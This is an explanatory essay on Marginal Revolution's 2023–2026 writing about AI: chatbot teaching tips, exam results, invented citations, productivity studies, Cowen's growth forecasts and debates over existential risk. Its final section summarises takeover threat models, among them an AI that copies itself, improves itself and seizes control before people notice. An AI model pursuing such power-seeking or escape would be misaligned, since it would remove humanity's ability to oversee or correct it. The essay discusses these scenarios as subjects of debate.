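# Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok on AI at Marginal Revolution in 2023

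## The blog, its authors and their use of chatbots for teaching

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University in Virginia, have written since 2003. Cowen has a doctorate in economics from Harvard, wrote the bestseller *The Great Stagnation*, hosts a podcast and is faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason. He and Tabarrok also founded Marginal Revolution University, which offers free online economics courses, and had been trying new ways to teach for about a decade before chatbots arrived. Their audience extends beyond economists. When Tabarrok posted a few paragraphs about an AI and an exam in January 2023, Business Insider and the Independent covered it, the latter in Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT rival passes university exam* (2023). In a twentieth-anniversary conversation excerpted on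 the blog, Cowen described two readers who had legally married each other on the site.

Two OpenAI products, ChatGPT and GPT-4, made AI the blog's main subject in 2023. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let anyone hold a typed conversation with a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce text. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. OpenAI said in its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted that day, that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real-world situations but matched them on various professional and academic tests.

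### First impressions

Cowen had hinted at something like this for most of 2022. When ChatGPT came out, he called it "bread crumbs, not dessert", a phrase the blogger Dorian Bandy (2022) quoted that December. Bandy accepted that Cowen might be right about the direction but doubted several of his specific claims, after watching the chatbot contradict itself when asked about a flying horse.

On 6 January 2023, in *ChatGPT and the revenge of history*, Cowen wrote that ChatGPT had done very well on his many questions about Jonathan Swift, Adam Smith and the Bible, and had rarely "hallucinated", or confidently made things up. On obscure Swift pamphlets, he rated it far above Google or Wikipedia. It did worse on living economists, repeatedly inventing co-authorships and jointly sponsored conferences. He guessed that about half its answers on whether two living people had worked together were made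 up.

Cowen wondered whether settled old texts are easier to predict than events still in progress. Another possible explanation is that an economist notices at once when a chatbot gives a colleague a false co-author, but takes longer to notice when it garbles a minor pamphlet of the 1720s. Cowen presumed that somebody would fix the bug.

The same month, in a Marginal Revolution post about his own career (2023), he expected fewer people to read any given piece of his because they would be playing with GPT instead. He already preferred "reading" GPT to reading most other people. He planned to give more talks in person. He also predicted that people who learned to use the tools would become significantly more productive and would produce the next big thing in learning and media, and that most current contributors would not be part of it. He thought well-known writers could carry on through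 the change if they chose, because enough older readers would still care what they think. In his Bloomberg column *AI is improving faster than most humans realize* (2023), he told a wider readership that many people were "in for a shock".

In February Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and later disclosed that it ran on an early GPT-4. In long conversations the chatbot slipped into a combative persona called Sydney. In the February posts at Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen urged everyone to read the technology analyst Ben Thompson's account of it and compared Sydney with the "daemon" of the Romantics. Thompson argued that the fuss over Bing's factual errors missed what was new, and Cowen evidently agreed.

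In *AI Claude Passes Law and Economics Exam* (2023), Tabarrok reported that Claude, a model from Anthropic, had earned a "marginal pass" on a blind-graded George Mason exam. He printed Claude's best answer, a list of reforms to copyright and patents, and faulted it for offering mostly opinion with only a little support. He still thought it was better than many human answers.

The answer has a worse fault, which his comments do not mention. Claude's first proposal was to shorten copyright terms so that works reach the public sooner, but its fourth was to lengthen the time before works enter the public domain so that owners can go on profiting. The fourth proposal contradicts the first, and it wrongly assumes a gap between the end of copyright and the start of the public domain. The prose is so even that a student could easily miss the contradiction.

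Tabarrok went further in conversation, assuring his colleague Bryan Caplan that existing AIs could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan, who predicted a C-minus, gave ChatGPT his 2022 midterm in labour economics and reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, on his blog Bet On It, that it scored 31 out of 100. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, as Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, though it scored only 3 out of 10 on a question that needed plain supply and demand. At least on that exam, Tabarrok's claim was wrong about the model he had in January but had become true by the end of March.

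Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester got a very different result. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), on his blog The Big Questions, he gave GPT-4 an exam made up of questions from his recent finals, and it scored 4 out of 90. A year later, in *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024), Marginal Revolution tried some of the same questions on a newer model, which also failed badly. One question that shows why involves a competitive industry that sells apples and a monopolist that sells pears at the same price. Which fruit should a shopper who likes both equally buy to conserve society's resources? The competitive price equals marginal cost, which is the cost of the resources used to produce one more apple, while a monopolist charges more than marginal cost. Since the prices are the same, the resources for one more pear must cost less than those for one more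 apple, so the shopper should buy the pear, though anyone who remembers only that monopoly is wasteful will choose the apple.

Landsburg writes his questions so that applying a textbook rule by reflex gives the wrong answer. Together, his exam and Caplan's give a fair picture of GPT-4 as an economics tutor in spring 2023. It was good on what most students are asked to learn, but poor on questions where a partial understanding leads to the wrong answer.

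### The teaching paper

Cowen and Tabarrok collected their advice that March in a working paper, *How to Learn and Teach Economics with Large Language Models, Including GPT* (2023). Most of the paper is practical, but it also explains a little about how the models work, and Tabarrok quoted those passages when he announced it in *Teaching and Learning Economics with the AIs*.

Their first point is that a chatbot is not a conversational interface to the internet. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time. Bing Chat could, but as an added feature. To demonstrate, they asked ChatGPT how Fred Flintstone resembles Hamlet, a question they could not find answered online. It replied that both struggle with purpose and identity, Hamlet over avenging his father and Flintstone over providing for his family. They thought the answer was not bad for a silly question.

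During training, developers use text to adjust billions of numbers, called the model's parameters. The model then runs on those numbers alone, so a chatbot is not a database. Cowen and Tabarrok noted that, as a result, a home computer could run a language model, if slowly, even though it could not store the internet.

The model uses its parameters to predict the next word. Given "the Star-Spangled", it will rate "Banner" as very likely. Cowen and Tabarrok objected to the conclusion that chatbots are therefore just autocomplete. Ordinary autocomplete guesses from what people have typed before, while a language model can complete sentences nobody has written because it has learned how concepts relate. For example, a car can be fast and red, but not fast and slow at once. Cowen and Tabarrok wrote that models "understand" such things in an as-if sense and probably build internal models of whatever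 the text is about.

The paper's practical half follows from next-word prediction. The output depends on the words so far, so changing the question changes the answer, sometimes a great deal. The university teacher behind the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics listed the paper's nine tips in *ChatGPT (and other large language models) for teaching and learning* (2023). Users should include detail and keywords in a question, make it sound smart and ask for expertise, and ask for the answer in an expert's voice. They should also ask for comparisons, lists and summaries of doctrines, vary how the answer is presented, keep asking follow-up questions, and use the model to generate new ideas and hypotheses.

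On 20 March, six days after GPT-4 came out, Cowen posted *What is the single best way of improving your GPT prompts?*, in which his favourite method was to ask for an answer in an expert's voice. The paper's example takes the question "What are the causes of inflation?" and adds "as it might be explained by Nobel Laureate Milton Friedman". Cowen's explanation is that the name steers the model towards a more intelligent part of the space of possible answers. The model predicts words based on its training text, which includes a great deal by and about Friedman, so adding his name to the question makes the words that usually appear with it more likely.

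The plain question will probably produce a survey that gives a line each to strong demand, rising costs, expectations and money growth. Friedman held that inflation comes from the money supply growing faster than output, so the answer to the longer question, which mentions him, should open with that claim and support it. That answer is sharper partly because it is narrower. Cowen did warn that a user may not agree with Friedman. But a beginner can't tell which parts of the answer are economics and which are Friedman's own views, and would do better to combine this tip with the one about comparisons and ask for Friedman and Keynes side by side.

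Cowen's evidence that the trick improves answers is thin. His post shows no pair of replies to the inflation question, though it does include an anecdote. A friend asked GPT-4 about the Norwegian author Jon Fosse and got a wrong answer, then asked for the answer a Fosse expert would give and got a very good one. But chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so a second try can be better even if the wording is the same. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania described a small experiment in *A guide to prompting AI (for what it is worth)*, on his blog One Useful Thing. He told GPT-4 to act as a genius writer, a great writer or just a writer, and polled his Twitter followers on the results. The flattery did not seem to help. Mollick called the poll unscientific, and it does not test the Friedman prompt, since Friedman's name gives the chatbot much more information than "genius"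 does. But the poll does count against the advice to make questions sound smart.

The worked problems were probably the most striking part of the paper for teachers. Cowen and Tabarrok showed ChatGPT solving, step by step, for the outcome of a market under perfect competition, under monopoly and under Cournot competition, in which a few firms each choose how much to produce given what the others produce. As a simple illustration, suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Under perfect competition, the price falls to 10 and firms sell 90 units. A monopolist maximises profit by selling 45 units at a price of 55. With two Cournot firms, each produces half the difference between 90 and the other's output, so each makes 30 units and the price is 40. Such problems are standard homework, and the teacher at Sex, Drugs and Economics had thought chatbots were still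 some way from solving them. After reading the paper, the teacher began to reconsider the weekly assignments in a first-year course.

### Invented references

ChatGPT's bad references are a problem closely related to the co-authorships Cowen ran into in January, and they matter more in a classroom. *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist* (2023), posted on the blog Economist Writing Every Day on 21 January, showed ChatGPT answering research questions in decent prose but with nonsensical references. Asked how experimenters measure attitudes to risk, it cited a real paper by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler on a different subject. In other answers it mixed correct references with papers that did not exist.

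The model can invent references for the same reason it could give the Flintstone answer. It has no stored list of papers to look up. According to teaching slides hosted by the American Economic Association, it produces text a piece at a time, and each piece is there because it is likely. A likely surname, year and title make a perfectly formed reference, but nothing in the process checks whether such a paper exists.

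In *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) measured how often this happens. They built prompts from every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification of economics and checked the references that came back. More than 30% of those from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, did not exist, and GPT-4 did only slightly better. Reliability also fell as the prompts became more specific, which is in tension with Cowen and Tabarrok's first tip, to surround a question with detail. Detail may well improve the explanation, but it also directs the model to narrower topics, on which it had less training text and has to fill in more.

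Cowen presumed that the bug would go away, but it was still there in 2025. The same blog reported, in *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025), that a repeat of the study that spring still found invented citations, now from models that could search the web. That year Marginal Revolution also published a claim on the strength of o3, an OpenAI model, and linked only to the chatbot's output. *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT* (Mann, 2025) reports that David Barry wrote a long case study of the claim, in which he tried to trace it to a source and mostly debunked it. Cowen had been writing about hallucinations since January 2023, so if he could make this mistake, a warning on the syllabus is unlikely to protect students from it.

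### A book that readers can question

In late 2023 Cowen released *GOAT: Who is the Greatest Economist of All Time and Why Does It Matter?*, which weighs the claims of Smith, Mill, Keynes, Hayek, Friedman and others. He put the book online for free, without a publisher, along with a chatbot running on GPT-4, so that people could read the chapters or type questions and get answers based on the text. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the book was "published within GPT-4" and that it was a personal gamble, since he had spent a lot of writing time on something nobody else was doing.

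The format makes sense as a response to his January forecast. If people would rather question a model than read an author, the author can give the model the book. This also partly solves the reference problem, because a chatbot with access to the text can quote from it. The Mercatus Center has since put a chatbot alongside its research, including the teaching paper.

Cowen repeated the experiment in March 2026 with *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, a short book about marginalism, which explains value and choice by the effect of one more unit. Readers can download the book or talk to an AI version of it, as the blog New Savanna noted in *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026). The economist Arnold Kling, who had read only the last of the book's four chapters, asked the AI version about Cowen's intuition for how language models work and how confident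 Cowen is in it. The book does not lay this out in one place. Kling published the response in *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*.

The reply was useful but a bit slippery. It began with whether language models will carry marginalist ideas forward, which was not the question. Then it quoted a passage in which Cowen credits computer science with the most successful attempts to model language and reasoning, which Kling found closer to his own view. It ended by rating Cowen "moderately confident but explicitly hedged". A reader can check the quotation in a minute, but the rating is the chatbot's inference, stated in the same assured tone, and a reader who has skipped three chapters would struggle to dispute it.

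### Chatbots in the university, 2026

On EconTalk (2026), the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, Cowen proposed that colleges devote a third of all course time to the use of AI. He didn't think this would displace much other material, because a class could learn to use AI while studying Homer's *Odyssey*. The 2023 paper had focused on how to write prompts, but Cowen now thought that skill would soon need no teaching and that students would instead need to learn what to ask, such as whether the poem was composed orally or what the people in it used for money.

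In a column for The Free Press, Cowen advised teachers to assume that every student has an invisible and very capable helper. To detect cheating, he proposed on EconTalk that students produce 2 or 3% of their work in a locked room. The college would compare this work with the rest and call in any student whose work in the room differed sharply in quality from the rest. In his own course on the history of economic thought, he requires students to use AI for part of their writing and grades the combined work to a higher standard. He would still teach students to write without AI, mainly to teach them to think.

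His boldest proposal was to let each student take one course run by AI, on a subject such as Tudor England, which small colleges often don't offer. The AI would draw up the reading list, set the quizzes and grade the papers, and a human coach with no special knowledge of the Tudors would supervise. Eventually, he suggested, a student might simply talk with one AI for a term and have a second AI grade the transcript.

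Roberts based his objection on his experience as president of Shalem College in Jerusalem, where first-year students read great books together in groups of 25 or fewer. Some of his students have come back from war and are reading the *Iliad*. He argued that struggling with it alongside others who have been through the same thing is a different education from fifteen weeks of conversation with a machine. Cowen answered that AI courses can have groups too, and that colleges should run the experiment and see where students go, as Adam Smith would have advised.

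That answer addresses the loneliness but not the struggle. Singh and colleagues (2025), in a preprint that the Economics Network summarises for lecturers, observe that learning something deeply involves a phase of doubt and "mental unrest", which a chatbot can cut short with a reassuring reply. They expect this to do most harm early in a course, and think chatbots can help later, when students know enough to be critical. If they are right, enrolment is a poor test, because students may well choose the course that spares them the discomfort they need to learn.

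The Tudor course has a second difficulty. Bröse and colleagues studied ChatGPT as an economics tutor, and their advice to teachers, as reported by Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), includes accepting that students will struggle to detect incorrect output. The lecturer catches the errors in an ordinary class, but in Cowen's version the coach doesn't know the subject and the grader is an AI.

Cowen still lectures because he thinks there is something vivid about people talking face to face. He told Roberts that he had asked his class to learn the economist David Ricardo's model from an AI and was about to teach it himself. The students could then compare the two lessons without having to tell him the result.

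## What they expected AI to do to research, jobs and growth

David Ricardo's model of trade also gave economists an early rule for using chatbots in their research. Ricardo showed that two countries gain from trade if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even when one of them is better at everything. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia applied the idea to language models, arguing that the language model should generate text, code and ideas, and the economist should judge them and organise the project.

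In *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research*, Marginal Revolution recommended a February 2023 working paper by Korinek. He described 25 uses of language models in six areas of economic research: ideas, writing, background research, data analysis, coding and mathematical derivations. He graded the uses from experimental to highly useful. In the journal version, *Generative AI for Economic Research*, Korinek (2023) called the models very capable at coding but only beginning to manage mathematical derivations. He expected the largest savings on "micro tasks" such as reformatting data or tidying references, which are often too small to be worth explaining to a human assistant.

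He also warned that the models sound authoritative even when they are wrong, which makes his division of labour harder to apply outside an economist's own area of expertise. He could not rule out that AI would eventually produce better economics than economists do.

### The first productivity studies

Korinek based his grades on his own trials, but other economists ran controlled comparisons. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, they asked a random half to sign up for ChatGPT. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used it. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time and the quality of their work was 18% higher, according to the abstract in Marginal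 Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). Cowen added that his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, had supported the study.

In an earlier draft of *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) reported that 68% of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. The group's grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output, so the experiment mostly measured how well ChatGPT writes a short piece by itself. Noy told MIT News that the time savings might be smaller in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write prompts.

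*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) had the advantage of studying a real workplace. It followed 5,179 customer support agents while a large software firm gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly gained, and the quality of the best agents' conversations may have fallen slightly. Marginal Revolution posted the abstract in April 2023.

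The economists think the tool passed on the habits of the best agents. When it broke down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before using it, so they had probably learned something. But the data did not cover wages or the firm's demand for labour, and a firm whose novices become faster might hire more of them or need fewer.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. In his Hayek lecture in London that year, Cowen said the ban had cut programming output by 50% overnight, according to summaries that GPT-4 wrote from an automatic transcript. A blogger who attended posted the summaries along with notes on the lecture, under the title *Tyler Cowen: Hayek lecture on economics, AI and large language models*.

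If that is what he said, he overstated the finding, though the paper's abstract makes that an easy mistake. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The daily chance that a programmer in Italy would release a finished version of some software halved, from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%. The drop lasted two business days and appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

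A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reported almost the opposite result. It covered more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. In the first two business days without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. One explanation is that beginners using ChatGPT had lost time to wrong answers they could not recognise. Programmers could get round the ban, and other AI coding tools still worked, so neither paper measures what programming would be like without AI.

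### From a faster task to a richer country

One can infer little about national output from a result about a task, even a reliable one, without knowing the task's share of the economy's work. Suppose ChatGPT saves 40% of the time people spend on a certain kind of writing, and such writing takes up 5% of all working time. It then saves 2% of all working time (40% of 5%). If people put the freed hours into equally productive work, output rises by about 2%. If the tool takes ten years to spread, annual growth is about 0.2 percentage points higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate.

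In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and a half of a percentage point to annual US growth, and he stressed that this was a guess. The column, which Advisor Perspectives (2023) reposted, starts from an income of about $80,000 per person growing at 2% a year. After 20 years that becomes about $119,000, while growth of 2.5% would bring it to about $131,000, or 10% more. To get that extra 10% from time savings alone, AI would have to save 40% of the time on tasks that fill almost a quarter of all working hours. So the top of Cowen's range is a fairly large claim, which would require AI either to spread far beyond memos and press releases or to speed up invention.

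Cowen's main argument for such a modest figure was that the development of Korea, China and India brought a huge amount of human intelligence into the world economy, including many potential researchers, yet US growth was higher in the 1960s than in recent decades. He credited the point to the economist Garett Jones and concluded that talent is valuable but "getting stuff done is just very difficult".

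The comparison is suggestive, but US growth might have slowed even more without those researchers. AI also differs from a new generation of engineers in that a company can copy a trained model in a day.

Other economists were more optimistic that spring. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) expected a "significant acceleration" in growth, because language models would make workers more productive and also raise the rate of innovation. Faster innovation is the important effect for long-run growth because it can keep raising output, whereas making office workers faster raises it once.

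Some went much further and considered explosive growth. Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*, debated what would follow from AI that could do most or all of the work people do, which GPT-4 could not. *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises the basic case, that such AI would let an economy accumulate labour as well as capital. Normally a country can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If AI can replace workers, the country can build both. Doubling both doubles output, and some of that output pays for more machines and AI workers. If the AI workers also do research, growth can speed up further.

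The case for explosive growth depends on AI doing nearly everything. If some essential steps still need a person, output can grow only as fast as people get through those steps. This is Cowen's main disagreement with believers in explosive growth. In 2026, Joel Hellermark, founder of the AI company Sana, asked him whether he was assuming a human bottleneck in every field. Cowen answered "That's right", according to the transcript of Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*.

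### The bottlenecks

By then Cowen (2025) had set out the argument in more detail in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, which began with what economists call cost disease. When one industry becomes more productive, its products get cheaper, and a larger share of spending goes to industries where productivity has barely risen. Those slower-improving industries still have to pay wages that keep up with everyone else's. Over time, therefore, the industries that improve most slowly make up a growing share of the economy.

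In 2026 Cowen estimated that government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits make up 40% to 50% of the US economy, and he expects these sectors to adjust very slowly. He forecast growth of 2.5% a year instead of 2%, while some in Silicon Valley predict 20% or 40%, as Lichtenberg reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026).

If half the economy keeps growing at 2%, the other half would have to grow at 38% for total growth to reach 20%, which seems very unlikely. But the other half would need to grow at only 6% for total growth to reach 4%, so the slow sectors alone can't explain why Cowen settles on 2.5%.

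Cowen relies on a precedent from 1995 to 1998, when, by his account, better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a percentage point. He accepts that AI is much better than the software of the 1990s but thinks this matters little, because the limit is how fast people and organisations change. A boss who tells a 40-year-old employee to relearn the whole job will meet resistance, and in many industries new companies will have to displace old ones, which can take a generation. In much of science, somebody still has to run the experiments. Electricity took about 40 years to transform the economy, and Cowen expects AI to be somewhat faster.

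This explains why his figure has stayed at the top of his 2023 range even though the models have improved enormously. It also means that no test of a model's ability can prove him wrong. But he told Hellermark that he would change his mind if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI.

Individuals have moved much faster than institutions. Hellermark said that over half of knowledge workers were using AI, up from almost none two or three years earlier, and wondered why so little of this showed up in economic statistics. Cowen answered that people finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes and keep the rest of the time for themselves, so their employer's output and profits don't rise. The calculation about writing tasks above depends on people putting the freed hours back into work, which many don't do if Cowen is right.

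He also thinks growth figures will miss much of what AI achieves. A cure for pancreatic cancer would lower the price of being cured from infinite to high, and statisticians have no good way to count that. He told Hellermark that in 30 years people would feel they had lived in "two completely different worlds". Yet the extra half point of annual growth he predicts would, over 30 years, make a country only about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been. The two predictions are consistent only if GDP leaves out most of the benefit, in which case the half point is mainly a forecast of measured growth.

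The forecast still matters for the government's budget because governments tax measured income. Cowen argues that growth of 2.5% would bring the $39 trillion US national debt under control. On a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, host Ryan Bourne pointed out that if AI's main benefit is longer lives, the government will pay pensions and medical bills for longer. Cowen expects that benefit, which weakens his case that AI will repair public finances.

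### Who gains and who loses

According to the blogger's notes on the Hayek lecture, Cowen said that routine office work and memorised facts would lose value. Charisma, looks, personal networks and the ability to manage an assistant would become more valuable, as would the work of carpenters and gardeners. He expected AI to become a cheap commodity whose users would get most of the benefit, and remarked that nobody talks about Gutenberg the billionaire.

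He has since become more specific, telling a conference in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" but that he expected it to change most jobs. He thinks the people most likely to lose out are successful lawyers and consultants who always did what others asked. In an example he gave Hellermark, someone earning $2 million a year in Manhattan ends up earning $350,000 at an energy company in Houston. He expects people with initiative to gain, including immigrants and workers in poorer countries who never had access to elite careers.

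The customer support study fits part of this, since the tool gave novices some of what had made the best agents valuable. The employment figures fit less well. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but said the employment gap it links to AI had widened to 19% for young workers. Cowen predicted that law firms would need fewer junior associates, but he mainly expected people at the top to lose income and status. So far the clearest signs of trouble are among people trying to start their careers, though these signs do not prove that AI is the cause.

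Economists disagree about how AI will affect the total number of jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains (cited in beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, thinks it will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, *AI & Tech Brief*, 2026).

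### The 2026 statement

On 13 July 2026 Korinek, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues released a short statement signed by more than 200 people, including Cowen and 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed the text. The signatories say AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now" to understand the change and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it.

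John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He wrote that nobody had steered the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power destroyed it. On the Cato podcast he added that economists normally look for a market failure before they call for regulation, and that the statement doesn't identify one. With US unemployment at 4.1% and little sign of AI in the productivity figures, he preferred to deal with problems as they appear.

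Waiting is sensible if AI spreads over decades, because governments will have time to see what goes wrong. But in the announcement of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek said that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may allow only a few years.

Cowen is much closer to Cochrane than to Korinek on speed. He had told Hellermark that AI was not "quite the industrial revolution". He could sign the statement without strictly contradicting himself, because it describes only what AI "may" and "could" do, and someone who expects half a point of extra growth can still want to prepare for more. The call to steer AI is harder to reconcile with his record. Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, asked how Cowen could have signed when any libertarian could have told him it would not end well. Kling attributed it to "mood affiliation", Cowen's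 own term for choosing a view because it suits one's mood.

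## Why Cowen rejected the arguments for AI doom, and the replies

Cowen's case against AI doom depends on nobody knowing where a radical new technology will lead, although his growth forecasts depend on his knowing roughly how fast institutions change. He made the case on 27 March 2023 in a Marginal Revolution essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Cowen was answering people who expect this to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The pessimist he named was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, where much of the argument has taken place. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

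Cowen had touched on AI risk in December 2022, in a talk on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) excerpted his remarks. He described the fear that an AGI "may pulp us into paperclips" and thought it an interesting historical question how that fear had become intertwined with work against malaria.

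The March essay argues that nobody can predict what AI will do in the long run, so a prediction of extinction deserves little weight. It also argues that the stable world Americans are used to is ending anyway, so they should at least get the benefits of AI.

### Nobody foresaw the printing press

Cowen wrote that when printing began, no one had any real idea what it would change. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and the wars of religion followed it. He thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing, and he thought the same of fire. He believed that people at the start of the fossil fuel era had known just as little about what would follow. He therefore thought the right attitude to AGI was "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely.

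He also had a theory of why intelligent people come to expect doom. It is hard to describe how a transformed society would work, whereas describing a catastrophe takes only a "boom!". So the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they get. This seems a fair warning about some speculative arguments. But it only gives people a reason to distrust their own pessimism, and doesn't help estimate how likely extinction is.

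The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone alive to read it will find no invention that killed everybody, whether humanity was safe all along or lucky.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would infer that it was harmless just because they didn't know what the aliens would do. Alexander said he could not work out what the strong version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three possible versions.

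On the first reading, things very rarely kill humanity, and without strong evidence we should stick with that low base rate. But the base rate depends on what AI is compared with. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. A more intelligent species has also arisen from an earlier human or prehuman one about a dozen times, and by Alexander's account it wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives 100%. Alexander overstates this second record, since some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones. Still, Cowen had given no reason to prefer the comparison with inventions.

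A second reading is that there are many possible futures and extinction is only one of them. The chance of extinction then depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If the aliens might share their technology, study us, turn out to be long dead, or kill us, there are four outcomes and the chance of death is 25%. Splitting the last one into death by weapons, by disease and by a botched landing makes three outcomes in six fatal, which raises the chance to 50%. If someone instead splits "share their technology" into ten different gifts, there are thirteen outcomes and the chance falls below 8%, though nobody has learned anything about the ship.

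The third reading is that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compared this to doctors who said in early 2020 that there was "no evidence" the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied it.

He then proposed his own rule, that someone who is totally ignorant about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50% chance, and anybody who gives another figure needs a reason. This rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios, because the probability depends on which question is asked. Someone totally ignorant would give a 50% chance to AI killing everyone, 50% to it leaving people alive and richer, and 50% to it leaving them alive and no richer. These add up to 150%, although exactly one of the three must happen.

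Alexander is still right that ignorance doesn't justify a low estimate either. His own estimate, a 33% chance of extinction from AI, came from thinking about the problem, not from the rule. He wanted to know Cowen's figure, since "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 1%, or the 5–10% that was the median estimate among AI researchers in a survey.

Cowen did not give one. In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he called Alexander's reply a "gross misrepresentation" and said it ignored, among other things, China and "Knightian uncertainty". The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds, such as a throw of dice, from uncertainty that nobody can put odds on. Alexander replied again, partly to address whether he had misunderstood the essay.

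If Cowen meant Knightian uncertainty, he had some reason to complain, because all three readings turn his agnosticism into a probability. But if he can't attach odds to the future, he also can't call extinction "distant" or say, as he does earlier in the same essay, that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, pointed out in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that he had heard this agnosticism before. A year earlier Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk, had written that AGI could come soon, and Cowen had said such forecasts made his head hurt. Progress then came quickly, and many of the people who had predicted it, including the founders of Anthropic, were also worried about losing control of AI. Their success in predicting the pace of AI counts against Cowen's claim that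 "no one" can see further than the short term, though it doesn't make them right about extinction.

### The route and the destination

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, answered the essay paragraph by paragraph and finished with five disagreements. The most important is about what counts as a specific scenario. Mowshowitz thinks that if people build something smarter and much faster than themselves that can copy itself and has a goal, it will by default take control of the future, and that most such futures are terrible for humans. On this view, many different scenarios end in extinction. In *AI #13* (2023), an issue of the newsletter, he made a similar point about prediction using chess: he could predict that Magnus Carlsen would beat him, but not how.

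He applied this to Cowen's example of fire. Nobody at the time could have predicted steel or the steam engine, but somebody might have made the vague but correct guess that humans would use fire to master more of nature, spread over the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depend on.

Mowshowitz's claim that most futures are bad also has a counting problem. He supported it partly by noting that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain nothing people would value. That is surely true, but engineers don't choose a mind at random. They train it on human writing and throw away the versions they dislike. Counting possible minds doesn't show how much this helps, which is the real dispute.

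A second disagreement was over detailed stories of sudden takeover, in which an AI improves itself, seeks power and wins before anybody notices. Mowshowitz found these much more likely than Cowen did, though his worry did not depend on them. The third was over the long run in general. Cowen doubts that anyone can usefully predict or steer it except by promoting economic growth, while Mowshowitz thinks doing so is difficult but possible.

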